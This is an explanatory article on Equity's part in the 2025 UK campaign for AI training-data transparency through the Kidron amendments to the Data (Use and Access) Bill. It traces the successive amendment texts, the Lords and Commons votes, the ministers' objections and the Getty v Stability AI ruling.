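# Equity and the campaign to make AI developers disclose training data in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill

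## Why a performers' union wanted AI training data disclosed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a United Kingdom statute on how businesses and public bodies hold, share and use data. In the first half of 2025, while it was still a bill, it was the subject of a long dispute about artificial intelligence and copyright. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, proposed a series of amendments (the Kidron amendments) that would have required AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train their models on. This kind of disclosure is called input transparency, as distinct from labelling what a model produces. The Lords repeatedly backed the requirement, but the government used its Commons majority to remove it each time, and the final Act required only reports.

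Equity, the British trade union for performers, was among the bodies that wanted AI developers to disclose their training data. In its *Evidence to the Public Bill Committee for the Employment Rights Bill* (2024), the union counted 50,000 members: actors, singers, dancers, puppeteers, stunt performers, voice artists, directors, designers and stage managers. Equity complained that AI developers had copied recordings of its members' work without permission or payment, which UK law already forbade. Because developers did not publish what they had copied, a performer could seldom show that a particular recording was in the training data. Equity wanted the existing law kept and enforced, whereas the government preferred to change it so that developers could train on any work unless its rights holder objected.

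### Who holds the rights in a recording

A television episode involves both copyright and performers' rights, which are separate. Copyright protects the script, the music and the film itself. It first belongs to people such as the writer, composer, producer and director, and contracts normally transfer it to the production company. An actor gets no copyright merely by appearing on screen, but does get performers' rights under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. In *Stop AI Stealing the Show*, Equity (2022) divided these into the right to consent to the recording of a performance and the right to control later use of the recording, including the making of copies.

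Most actors give up many of their rights when they sign a contract. Liam Budd, Equity's industrial officer for recorded media, told MPs that members typically assign or license their rights to the producer, according to the House of Commons transcript of a committee hearing on 11 December 2024. The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), which is separate from the union, collects payments for screen performers. It wrote in its *Response to Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that whenever performers have held exclusive rights they could assign, their contracts with producers have compelled them to do so.

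The rights a producer acquires depend on the contract's wording. Mathilde Pavis, a legal consultant who gave evidence alongside Budd, contrasted contracts that transfer rights for one production with "buy-out" clauses that cover every use in perpetuity, including uses not yet invented. BECS believed that the standard agreements Equity negotiates do not transfer rights for AI training. It conceded that producers might challenge this reading, and that some performers had signed non-Equity contracts allowing AI training for a single fee.

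An actor who appeared in one episode of a drama may want damages or a fee from a developer training a model to generate video. The actor first has to establish that the developer copied that episode, that the actor still held the right to authorise copying for this purpose, that no licence or legal exception covered it, and that UK law applied, which is doubtful if the copying took place abroad. A lawyer with the contract in hand can make progress on most of this, but usually only the developer knows whether it copied the episode, and the rest of the claim depends on that. BECS argued that developers had skipped licensing because it was slower and more expensive than ignoring the law, and because they knew that secrecy and the cost of litigation would protect them. That motive is hard to prove, but whatever the developers' reasons, performers cannot negotiate a price for a use they do not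 know about.

Campaigners wanted detailed disclosure because an actor could not tell from a description such as "publicly available video" whether their work had been used. BECS asked developers to publish information about each work they ingested, along with web addresses, collection dates, the legal basis for using each source and the names of their crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically). Developers replied that records of training data are commercially sensitive. BECS answered that these records are not trade secrets, and that rights holders' interest in knowing about the use of their work should prevail in any case.

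Even a complete list of training data would have helped actors less than studios. BECS reported that developers who license film and television deal only with the copyright owner or distributor, and it doubted that performers would get a fair share of the money. It therefore asked that, if licensing failed performers, developers be required by statute to pay them, under a right that performers could sign away only to a collecting body. Disclosure also does not prevent imitation. Performers' rights cover recordings and copies of recordings, and Equity reads the 1988 Act as not covering a synthetic voice that merely resembles an actor's.

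### From synthetic voices to training data

Equity first focused on AI's imitation of performers. Its 2022 report was based on a survey, open from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022, that received 430 responses from people in the performing arts. Of these, 36% (61% of audio artists) had seen job listings that involved AI, and 18% had done such work. Among those who had done it, 79% felt they had not fully understood their performers' rights before signing. About 65% of all respondents (93% of audio artists) thought AI threatened employment in the sector, and 93% wanted a law against using AI to reproduce a performance without the performer's consent.

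The survey's numbers are small. Eighteen per cent of 430 is about 77 people, so the finding on misunderstood contracts concerns roughly 60 of them, at a time when Equity had over 47,000 members. The survey is better evidence of what worried performers than of how common AI work was. Several respondents described recording sessions that turned out to be for voice synthesis, or confidentiality agreements they had to sign before anyone would explain the job.

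Equity's six recommendations to government followed from those worries, but they did not include a duty on AI developers to disclose their training data. Equity asked the government to extend performers' rights to AI-made imitations, create image rights that a person could register, as in Guernsey, and implement the Beijing Treaty, which gives screen performers moral rights such as the right to object to distortion of their work. It also wanted the UK to adopt parts of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, under which companies that have acquired performers' rights must report how they use the work and what it earns.

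A Conservative government plan made training a more pressing issue. Text and data mining is the computer analysis of large bodies of material, which normally have to be copied first. UK law allows such copying without the rights holder's permission, but only for non-commercial research. The Conservatives proposed to extend this exception to any purpose, with no way for rights holders to refuse. The Stage reported an open letter from Equity's Audio Committee to Dean Russell, then the minister for enterprise and markets, urging the government to abandon the plan. The committee argued that performers were especially exposed because they have less control over where their work appears and often cannot get it taken off the internet. It said that if ministers insisted on the exception, they should at least exclude data on a person's image, voice or likeness. An MP later told the Commons, in a debate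 reproduced as Street Guide's *Parliamentary Debate*, that Equity thought the plan could be a "huge assault on the property rights" of its members. The Conservatives dropped the plan.

By 2024 Equity was also addressing AI developers. It signed a letter to them organised by the Creators' Rights Alliance, a federation of creators' unions and associations, which covered performers' rights as well as authors' copyright. Equity explicitly called for disclosure in written evidence to the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee. Broadcast reported that Equity wanted the government to make the operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models comply with UK copyright law, even when training took place abroad. It also wanted them to disclose the identity and purpose of their crawlers and the copyrighted works they had scraped. The evidence referred to reports that ministers were considering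 a new copyright exception, which suggests that Equity wrote it before the government published its proposals.

Equity had asked for much the same thing as the first Kidron amendments. *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Kidron's evidence to MPs, described clauses that would keep the duty on AI firms to seek a licence and would secure compliance by all web scrapers and general-purpose models linked to the UK. The similarity does not show whether Equity had any hand in the drafting, because by then much of the creative sector was making these demands.

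In the Morning Star in September 2025, after the Act had passed, Equity general secretary Paul W Fleming put "transparency, consent and remuneration" at the heart of the union's case: artists should know how others will use their work, decide whether to agree to it, and be paid. Consent and payment depend on transparency, because an actor who does not know their work is being used cannot refuse or charge for it.

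### The consultation of December 2024

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 opened its own consultation on 17 December of that year and closed it on 25 February 2025. UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* gave three aims: greater trust and transparency between the two sectors, more control and pay for rights holders, and access for AI developers to high-quality material. Ministers offered four options, numbered from zero:

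- Option 0 left the law as it was.
- Option 1 strengthened copyright by requiring a licence in all cases.
- Option 2 created a broad data mining exception, much like the abandoned Conservative plan.
- Option 3, which the government preferred, created an exception with an opt-out. In the official wording, which Lees and Pavis (2025), in *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in their reply, it "allows right holders to reserve their rights, supported by transparency measures".

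Ministers had attached transparency to the option that removed the need for permission, which partly explains the fight over the Bill. BECS complained that they had left transparency out of Options 0 and 1 to discourage people from choosing them, and it chose Option 1 with disclosure added. The Kidron amendments also separated disclosure from any new exception and used it to support the existing law.

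The opt-out was harder for performers to use than for most rights holders. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, an organisation that campaigns for licensed training data, told the December hearing that rights holders cannot opt out the many lawful copies of their work on websites they do not control. BECS pointed out that robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers to stay away, applies to a whole site rather than a single film, and that performers do not run the site. A film also has many contributors, who may disagree about whether to reserve it. Budd advised the committee to "absolutely abandon" the opt-out and asked for specific questions on performers' rights, which tended to be neglected in debates about copyright owners. Ministers did not abandon their preference for the opt-out until March 2026. Jarvis (2026) recalled in *Equity welcomes government’s shift in AI copyright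 policy* that Equity had been calling it the legalising of theft.

The Bill never contained a copyright exception for AI developers, and the Conservatives did not launch the 2024 consultation on one, but accounts of this period often get one of these points wrong. The Conservatives had proposed and dropped an earlier exception. UKTN's *Artists call on trade unions to back AI protections*, for example, described the Bill as one that would determine whether developers could lawfully use copyrighted material without permission. Before Kidron's first amendments, the Bill did not address AI developers' unlicensed use of copyrighted work, according to the News Media Association's *Response to the Data (Use and Access) Bill Committee’s Call for Evidence*. A person could therefore publicly oppose the exception without taking a position on the Bill, which makes Equity's part in the campaign harder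 to determine.

### What Equity did while the Bill was in Parliament

Equity's best-documented move of early 2025 was aimed at employers. Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025) reports that in February the union wrote to those four (Pact is the trade association of UK film and television producers), the audiobook company Audible and the video games trade body UKIE. Equity was concerned that content owners were licensing content to AI companies for training, a use nobody had contemplated when the performers signed their contracts. It asked for all past, present and future use to rest on "informed consent, transparency and compensation", and threatened to go to court if necessary. A duty on developers to disclose their training data would have helped here too, since it could have alerted actors to recordings that producers had licensed to developers,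 as well as those that developers had taken.

On 12 May, the day of one of the Lords votes, delegates at Equity's annual conference in Derry unanimously passed a motion asking the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong, to lobby for a "regime of personality rights" over voice and likeness and for enforcement of data protection law. Morning Star's *Creatives need a 'regime of personality rights' to protect them against AI* reported that Equity would also campaign against a text and data mining exception. The article covered the push for Kidron's amendment separately and did not attribute any part in it to the union.

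Fleming came closest to the subject in an interview with Rodgers, published a few weeks later as *Equity's Paul W Fleming*. Fleming accused developers of stealing members' work and the government of wanting to legalise the theft. Fleming also complained that performers' work went into these systems "without their knowledge". Rodgers brought up the revolt in Parliament, but Fleming, as quoted, did not mention the Kidron amendments.

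No known Equity statement names the amendments, and no published briefing from the union to MPs or peers in support of them has been found. Other unions were more direct. InPublishing's *Peers vote in favour of AI transparency amendment* reported that, after the Lords vote of 19 May, the National Union of Journalists urged the government to support copyright owners. Equity may well have briefed peers in private, and it may have made a statement that has been overlooked. On present evidence, it is safer to say only that Equity campaigned for the changes the amendments would have made.

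Equity's links to the organised campaign were mostly indirect. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of publishers, music companies, news groups and creators' bodies, launched on 16 December 2024, the day before the consultation opened, with principles on licensing, control and transparency, and growth. It also released a YouGov poll in which 80% of respondents said that AI companies should have to make their training information public. *Creative Rights In AI Coalition call on UK government to protect copyright* (Harteam Moore, 2024) listed 41 founding members, including the Creators' Rights Alliance, to which Equity belongs, but not Equity itself. The coalition later grew to more than 70 members, including BECS. It is unclear whether Equity ever joined in its own name.

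It is also unclear whether Equity took part in the spring's two main public events. In May more than 400 people and organisations signed a letter asking the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to back Kidron's amendment. Meadows (2025), in *Society calls on government to back Lords amendment to data bill*, named the actor Ian McKellen among the signatories, with Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush, but McKellen's signature does not show that Equity backed the letter. On 7 May campaigners rallied opposite Parliament. UK Music's *Creative industries and politicians join forces at Parliament with urgent call* (2025) described a crowd of musicians, industry leaders and politicians, but this description does not show whether Equity sent anyone.

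The allies who committed themselves were mainly businesses and their trade bodies. The News Media Association asked MPs to keep Kidron's clauses in the Bill, and the record companies' body, BPI (2025), called transparency the single best way for the government to encourage licensing. Pact joined the coalition and signed the letter to Starmer. In *Baroness Kidron’s AI Bill Amendments Pass in Lords*, published the day after the 12 May vote, Oyama (2025) asked Pact's members to write to their MPs.

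Pact was an awkward ally for Equity, which was negotiating AI terms with it at the time and had named it in the February letter. Both opposed the exception and stood to gain from disclosure, but producers usually hold the copyright, so a developer that had to reveal its sources would probably approach them first for a licence. An actor's share of the fee would still depend on the contract with the producer.

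## What the amendments said and how the two Houses voted, January to June 2025

The Kidron amendments became narrower between January and June 2025. The first version would have required ministers to set up a detailed disclosure regime with fines, while the last one the Lords passed would have required them to publish only a statement and a draft bill. Kidron rewrote the text after successive refusals, and parliamentary procedure shaped what she could usefully propose.

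### How the Houses settle their differences

A UK bill normally becomes law only after the House of Commons and the House of Lords agree on the same text. The Data (Use and Access) Bill began in the Lords, went to the Commons, and came back in May with the Commons' changes. The Bill then passed back and forth in a stage known as ping-pong, in which each House dealt only with the points still in dispute. When one House rejects an amendment, the other can drop it, insist on it, or offer a replacement, known as an amendment in lieu.

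When the Commons rejects a Lords amendment, it gives a reason. If the amendment involves public money, the Commons can cite financial privilege, its claim to the final say on such measures, and need give no other reason. MPs can still accept such an amendment. On 14 May the Chair told them that Kidron's proposal engaged financial privilege, but promised to record a waiver if they agreed to it, according to the text of Hansard (the official report of debates) on Westminster Brief. By convention, the Lords do not insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on this ground, but they can propose something different, as they did in May.

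### The January clauses and their removal

Kidron's main January clauses, set out in UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025), did not bind developers directly. They told the government to make regulations, which are detailed rules under an Act, and to put drafts before both Houses within six months of the Act's passing. The regulations would have applied to operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK, and covered four matters:

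- **Compliance:** operators would have to obey UK copyright law throughout a model's life, even if the copying took place abroad.
- **Crawlers:** operators would have to publish each crawler's name, owner and purposes, say who received its data, and give copyright owners a contact point. They would need separate crawlers for search, for training and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. A website that blocked a crawler could not become harder to find in a search engine as a result.
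- **Works:** operators would have to disclose the web addresses their crawlers visited, the text and data they trained on, how and when they obtained it, and information that could identify individual works. They would update all this monthly.
- **Enforcement:** the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, could demand information, order compliance and impose fines up to the higher maximum in data protection law (£17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater). Copyright owners harmed by a failure to disclose could also sue.

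A fifth clause dealt with technical solutions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *Data (Use and Access) Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025). Peter Dalton, a partner at the firm, thought the clauses would help copyright owners identify works used in training, but expected the government to wait for the results of its consultation.

On 28 January the Lords voted on a minor amendment requiring the regulator to report on how well it performed its new enforcement duties. It passed by 145 votes to 126, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), and the other amendments in the group went into the Bill with it.

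The clauses lasted about six weeks, until the government removed them on 11 March in Commons committee, where a small group of MPs examines a bill line by line. The data minister, Chris Bryant, said that ministers supported many of the Lords' changes in principle but that the changes did not belong in this Bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK government ditches AI copyright protection proposals from data bill*). The Commons later added duties for the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months (UK Parliament, *Commons Amendments*).

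On 7 May opposition MPs tried to restore some of what the committee had removed. The Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins moved New Clause 2, which lost by 88 votes to 286. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025), no Labour MP voted for it, and only six of the 121 Conservatives did; the other 115 were absent. New Clause 2 repeated only the January clause on compliance with copyright law, so the vote is weak evidence of what MPs thought about disclosure, particularly given the Conservative absences.

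### Two versions refused on grounds of cost

When the Bill returned to the Lords, Kidron focused on the January clause about works. Commons amendment 49 had deleted it, so her replacement was numbered 49B, and later proposals and reasons took further letters. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason* gives the three versions the Lords passed during ping-pong and the Commons' reasons for refusing them.

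Amendment 49B applied to any "trader" that made an AI model available and had a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market. It also covered businesses that processed data for such a trader. Both would have to publish information about the text and data they used, and give copyright owners an effective way to identify each of their works in it. They would also have to name their bots and the companies responsible for them, and state what each bot was for.

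The new text no longer included the January version's general duty to comply with copyright law, its requirement for separate crawlers or the right of copyright owners to sue over a failure to disclose. Updates would be due at intervals set by ministers instead of monthly, and ministers would have 12 months instead of six to produce draft regulations. They could also apply lighter rules to small companies. Enforcement was still compulsory, but it now used powers from Part 1 of the Bill, which concerns the sharing of customer and business data. The terms "trader" and "data holder" also came from Part 1. Kidron was probably trying to answer the complaint that disclosure did not belong in a data bill.

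The Lords passed amendment 49B on 12 May by 272 votes to 125. UK Parliament's division list shows that 156 Conservatives, 53 Liberal Democrats, 39 crossbenchers (peers without a party) and seven Labour peers voted in favour. The Commons rejected the amendment two days later, saying only that it would involve "charges on public funds". The Commons did not specify the cost, though a regulator would have needed money to enforce the rules.

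Kidron's next version, 49D, gave ministers more discretion and more time. Regulations would still have to make AI companies give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information", enough to identify which of their works a company had used and how it had obtained them. But the companies would no longer have to publish anything. 49D also dropped the separate duty to name bots and made enforcement optional. Ministers would not have to produce draft regulations until six months after the government's report on copyright and AI. That report could take 12 months, so the drafts might not appear until 18 months after the Bill became law.

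The Lords passed this weaker version on 19 May by a larger majority, 289 votes to 118 according to UK Parliament's record, although some accounts give 287. Conservative support fell to 123, but 67 crossbenchers and 18 Labour peers now voted for it.

On 22 May the Chair again told MPs that the amendment engaged financial privilege, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). The Commons rejected it by 195 votes to 124, according to the vote-tracking site Beyond the Vote (2025). MPs gave the same financial reason as before, even though the amendment now made enforcement optional. Kidron later complained in a speech that the Commons had set "a very low bar" for invoking financial privilege (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*).

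### A draft bill, and the risk of losing the real one

Amendment 49F, which Kidron moved on 2 June, would have required the government to tell the Commons, within three months of publishing its report, how much copyright infringement was taking place in AI training, what harm it did and whether existing powers were adequate. On the same day, the government would have had to publish a draft bill on transparency for committees in both Houses to examine. The amendment itself imposed no disclosure duty on anyone, and it did not require the government to introduce the draft bill in Parliament or Parliament to pass it.

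Kidron's new amendment had much less legal force than 49D, but the draft bill it required had to contain more. The bill would have made companies name any third parties that supplied them with data, and it had to provide for enforcement. According to Parallel Parliament's text of the debate, Kidron told peers that ministers had said one version was too comprehensive and the next had come too soon. She still preferred 49D and described the new amendment as a "just in case".

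UK Parliament records that the Lords passed 49F by 242 votes to 116. The next day the Commons rejected it by 317 to 185, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025). Instead of relying on cost again, MPs said that the planned report and impact assessment made the statement unnecessary, and that it was wrong to require draft legislation within three months of those documents.

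Without a financial objection, the Lords were freer to insist. On 4 June the government offered some concessions on its report, including an earlier deadline, but Kidron asked peers to stand by 49F. They did so by 221 votes to 116, according to UK Parliament. Only 83 Conservatives voted with her, about half as many as on 12 May, perhaps largely because their front bench opposed drawn-out disputes with the Commons. The government had now lost five Lords votes on the subject, one in January and four in ping-pong, so accounts of four defeats and of five can both be right.

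The vote put the whole Bill at risk. In what parliamentarians call double insistence, one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it without offering an alternative, and the bill falls because neither has anything left to consider. Kidron told peers before the vote that the Commons could accept 49F, offer a replacement, or insist on rejecting it and lose the Bill. She promised to accept its choice and not to press the case again. She did not want the Bill to fail, since it also contained measures for bereaved parents that she had campaigned for.

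On 10 June the Commons insisted on rejecting 49F but attached amendments in lieu. These gave the Lords new proposals to consider, which avoided double insistence and kept the Bill alive. The government would report within nine months instead of 12 and make a progress statement within six. The report would also cover enforcement and AI systems developed abroad, but the amendments did not require any developer to disclose anything. Bryant acknowledged that ministers had already tabled them in the Lords, where peers had not voted on them, according to Westminster Brief's text of the debate. The next day Kidron objected to the "pretence" that they were amendments in lieu in any meaningful sense.

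### Lord Berkeley's attempt

The last attempt came on 11 June from Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and crossbencher. His amendment, 49U, would have changed the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 to make AI firms state publicly which copyright works they used and how they obtained them. Firms would not have had to disclose works they had licensed. Berkeley thought this exemption would encourage licensing, since firms regard their choice of training data as a competitive advantage and would pay to keep it private.

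He had also designed the amendment to avoid financial privilege. Copyright owners would use the public statements to bring their own cases, so no regulator would need funding. Bryant had told MPs the day before that enforcing copyright was not the government's job, and Berkeley argued that this removed the objection about cost.

Peers were tired of the dispute by then. The government's chief whip said they had spent nine and a half hours on the last four rounds of ping-pong, more than a fifth of their time on the Bill. Berkeley said he would call a vote if the government gave no meaningful response, and the Conservative Lord Forsyth promised to support him. Kidron kept to her promise and did not plan to vote. The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, repeated that the government would not prejudge its consultation. Westminster Brief's text shows that Berkeley then withdrew the amendment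 without a vote. He said that many Labour peers felt torn and that he did not want to put them through another division. The government's amendments stood because no rival text was left.

### What a voice actor would have learned

The table compares the four versions that the Lords passed.

| Version | Who must disclose | What | To whom | By when | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January clauses | Operators of crawlers and general-purpose models linked to the UK | Web addresses, data used, individual works, crawler details | Copyright owners on request; crawler details on an accessible platform | Draft regulations 6 months after the Act | Regulator's fines; copyright owners can sue |
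| 49B | Businesses offering AI models in the UK, and firms processing their data | Data used, individual works, bot details | Copyright owners, through published data and a way to find their works | Draft regulations 12 months after the Act | Compulsory, with fines available |
| 49D | Businesses offering AI models in the UK | Works used and how obtained | Copyright owners | Draft regulations 6 months after the government's report | Optional |
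| 49F | Nobody without a further Act | Draft bill to cover works used, how obtained and third-party suppliers | Copyright owners | Draft bill 3 months after the government's report | Draft bill must provide for it |

Suppose a voice actor reads a novel for an audiobook publisher. A crawler copies the recording from a website, and a developer trains a speech model on the copy and sells the model in the UK. The novelist owns the copyright in the text, the publisher owns the copyright in the sound recording, and the actor has performers' rights in the reading.

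None of the disclosure provisions mentioned performers. They referred to copyright owners and their works, and the 1988 Act deals with copyright and performers' rights in separate parts. Kidron's texts did not define "copyright owner", but the government's additions to the Bill gave the term its meaning in Part 1 of that Act, which covers only copyright. Ministers would probably have followed that definition when writing the regulations. The January clause on compliance was broader because it required operators to obey copyright law "including" the 1988 Act. An actor could have argued that this covered performers' rights, but the clause would not have revealed whether anyone had copied a recording of their performance.

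Under the January clause on works, the developer would have had to disclose the audiobook's web address, when and how it collected the file, and information identifying the work. The actor might not have been able to see any of this. Regulations had to make it accessible to copyright owners on request, and Kidron told MPs that copyright holders would learn about their own work "and nothing else", which suggests a private search rather than a public register. The actor could have looked up who ran the crawler, but would probably have had to ask the publisher or novelist whether it had taken the audiobook.

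Amendment 49B would have left the actor in much the same position. The publisher could have searched for the recording, but the actor would have had to rely on the published data being detailed enough to reveal it. Under 49D, the developer would have owed information only to copyright owners, so the actor would have learned nothing unless one of them passed it on, which no version required. Under 49F, neither the actor nor the publisher would have learned anything unless Parliament passed another Act. An actor who had produced the audiobook independently and kept the copyright, however, would have had the same access as any other copyright owner.

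Berkeley's public statement might have helped the actor most, since anyone could have read it. If it identified the audiobook, the actor would not have needed the publisher's help. But if the publisher had licensed the recording to the developer, the exemption would have let the developer leave it out, and the actor would have had no warning of the kind of deal that Equity had raised with Audible and other companies in February.

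## The government's objections and the replies

Peter Kyle, Chris Bryant and Baroness Jones, the three ministers who argued against the Kidron amendments, all said they supported transparency. Kyle, the technology secretary, called it "the foundation" of any future solution. Most of their objections were about when and how to legislate. They argued that the Bill was about something else, that officials were still reading the consultation responses, that the subject needed one comprehensive law, and that the dispute was delaying other measures. They also raised two objections to disclosure itself: that UK law could not govern training done abroad, and that detailed records would burden developers and might drive some away.

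### A data bill and an unfinished consultation

Kyle told MPs on 22 May that the Bill was "never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Jones said that about 11,500 people and organisations had answered the consultation, and asked peers whether they would tell those respondents that their views were irrelevant because the outcome was already in statute. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, agreed with the government. It objected to "piecemeal, late-stage amendments" and wanted the government to finish its economic assessment and its work on standards, transparency and licensing first.

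Kidron replied on 2 June that the government's own press release had presented the Bill as a way to unlock data for economic growth, and that a licensing market would produce growth. The parliamentary clerks had not objected to her amendments. She also reminded Jones of a January 2024 speech, made when Labour was in opposition. In it, according to UK Parliament, Jones hoped that a bill on digital markets would deliver "long-overdue copyright protection". Copyright belongs no more obviously in a digital markets bill than in a data bill, so the government's objection that the Data Bill was the wrong place for it was weak.

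The consultation was a better reason to wait, because ministers had asked the public about transparency and had not yet read all the answers. Kidron thought most respondents would be delighted if the government acted at once. Bryant said the responses were more varied than people presumed. Later amendments 49D and 49F largely met the objection about timing by letting ministers publish their report before producing any rules or draft bill. Jones still said that requiring any legislation at that stage would prejudge the work. The government published the report in March 2026, so it can no longer cite unread responses as a reason for delay.

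Ministers had also prejudged the consultation to some extent by naming the opt-out as their preferred option. On 22 May Kyle said he regretted that this had made him appear to take a side. He had believed that an opt-out could bring the two sectors together, "but I now accept that that is not the case". He did not say that he had abandoned it, although an MP had asked him to. The consultation had offered disclosure as part of the opt-out package, so his admission weakened the case for postponing disclosure. As one peer had pointed out on 12 May, creators would need transparency under either an opt-in or an opt-out.

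Kyle also told MPs that existing copyright law was "very certain" but "not fit for purpose". Kidron's supporters welcomed his statement that the law was certain, since they had always said it needed enforcing rather than rewriting. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, thought calling the law unfit for purpose was worse than describing it as uncertain, as the government had done earlier.

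Bryant also objected to 49F on constitutional grounds. According to Hansard, he told MPs on 3 June that one session of Parliament cannot bind a later one, and that he knew of no previous bill that had required a future bill and specified its contents. He asked who would decide that the draft bill had broken the law if it lacked adequate enforcement measures. He also thought a draft bill would cause delay, because a real one would still have to follow. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, accused him of "dancing on the head of a pin", arguing that all legislation binds later governments in some way. Bryant was probably right that 49F was an awkward device, but Kidron had turned to it only after the Commons refused 49D.

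### Disclosure as part of a package

Bryant wanted to deal with AI and copyright "in the round". On 14 May, according to Hansard, he said the matters to settle together included transparency, technical standards, access to high-quality data, enforcement, personality rights and the copyright status of works made by AI. He expected text, images, music and sound to need different technical solutions. He also pointed out that amendment 49B would have no immediate effect.

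The government's argument was strongest on enforcement. Bryant said transparency measures were pointless without a means of enforcing them. He said 49B left ministers to design one, which he thought needed its own bill. Jones said no existing body had the skills and resources to do the work. Kyle objected that 49D gave ministers powers without specifying how to use them, so his successors might use them in very different ways.

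Kidron replied that the government could not "have it both ways" by rejecting her January clauses as too comprehensive and then calling a lighter version incomplete. Each criticism was reasonable for the draft it addressed, but together they left her with no draft the government would accept, and ministers did not write one themselves.

As a compromise, several Labour MPs suggested that the government take a reserve power now and use it only if voluntary arrangements failed. Polly Billington cited the "Napster clause" of the Digital Economy Bill, which Labour ministers had introduced before the 2010 election to reassure the music industry that they could act if illegal downloading got worse. Bryant replied that MPs cannot amend regulations, only accept or reject them, and that a transparency duty might need a new criminal offence. The precedent is also mixed. Lord Vaizey, who became a minister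 in 2010 and sided with Kidron, had told peers on 12 May that the 2010 legislation's measures against people who downloaded music were "completely unworkable", according to Hansard.

The government was inconsistent about its powers. On 11 June a peer asked Jones why ministers would not take a power they could leave unused. According to Hansard, she replied that ministers' existing powers were enough to make regulations once they had finished their work. She did not identify those powers, and if they existed, it is hard to see why Bryant had thought a full bill necessary.

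Kyle offered working groups of creators and technologists on transparency, licensing and technical standards instead of a duty to disclose. Ministers hoped these might produce voluntary arrangements in the meantime. An MP reminded Bryant that the previous government's working group had collapsed because AI companies did not engage, and Bryant promised to make sure they did this time.

Ministers had a stronger argument when they said that disclosure would not be enough for people without money. Bryant contrasted the picture agency Getty Images, which had "deep pockets" and could hire lawyers, with individual artists who could not. Jones said transparency would not be a "silver bullet" for small creators seeking redress. Most actors are in the same position. Kidron replied that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce", which is true of rich and poor claimants alike. The cost of going to court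 justifies adding cheaper remedies to disclosure, but it is a poor reason to withhold disclosure.

### Training outside the UK

Kyle warned MPs not to imagine that the UK had "extraterritorial reach that we simply do not have". He said companies had already copied much of the creative content on the internet, usually in other countries. According to UK Parliament, Jones told peers on 4 June that copying abroad falls under the law of the country where it happens. She declined to comment on the cases then before the courts.

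The most important of those cases was Getty's claim against Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It went to trial in the High Court in June 2025, the same week the Lords stopped insisting on changes to the Bill. Getty alleged that Stability infringed its copyright by training the model on its photographs, but dropped this claim before the trial ended because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty kept a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" made elsewhere.

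Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as software. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights (the numbers a model learns during training) do not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over early versions of the model that sometimes generated Getty's watermark. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement.

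The Getty case supports Kyle on liability. On the High Court's reading, offering a model in the UK does not itself infringe UK copyright, even if the model was trained abroad on British work, provided it contains no copies. The case also shows the limits of disclosure. Getty already had good evidence that its pictures were in the training data, because Stability had used a public dataset. But Getty had no copying in the UK to point to, and a list of works would not have changed that. The January clause applying UK copyright law to copying abroad was meant to close this gap, but Kidron had dropped it by May.

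Kyle's objection is weaker against disclosure itself. Parliament can attach conditions to selling a product in the UK wherever the company made it, and 49B and 49D applied to businesses that offered AI models to UK users. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to models placed on the EU market. A foreign developer with no UK office might ignore such a duty or withdraw its model, but that is a problem of enforcement, not jurisdiction. The High Court's ruling does make the information less useful to British claimants, who might learn of copying that a UK court cannot remedy. They could still use the information to sue in the country where the copying happened, or to press for a licence. A reversal on appeal would make it much more useful in UK courts.

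### The burden on developers

On 12 May, Jones set out the government's practical objections to disclosure. Amendment 49B required a way to identify individual works, but much of the material on the internet has no clear metadata (information attached to a file, such as its title and owner). Nobody had assessed what compliance would cost. Jones saw a real risk that AI companies, including British ones, would start "thinking twice" about developing and offering their services in the UK.

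Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who had founded two AI companies, calculated that establishing the copyright status of every item in a typical training set of a billion items would take 31 years and eight months, at one second per item. Small UK developers were training models on a hundredth of that data, which would still take a third of a year to check. He also cited a JL Partners survey of 500 UK developers and investors, in which 66% said that projects would move abroad if UK data laws were more restrictive than those elsewhere.

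The arithmetic is right, but it assumes one checker working through the items in sequence. A thousand checks running in parallel would get through a billion items in under 12 days. More importantly, 49B did not obviously require developers to identify every owner, and a searchable index might have been enough. The survey asked about restrictive data laws in general, and people with a stake in the answer have reason to overstate how readily they would leave. An opposition MP told Kyle on 22 May that ministers had heard similar warnings before earlier technology laws and that the companies had never acted on them.

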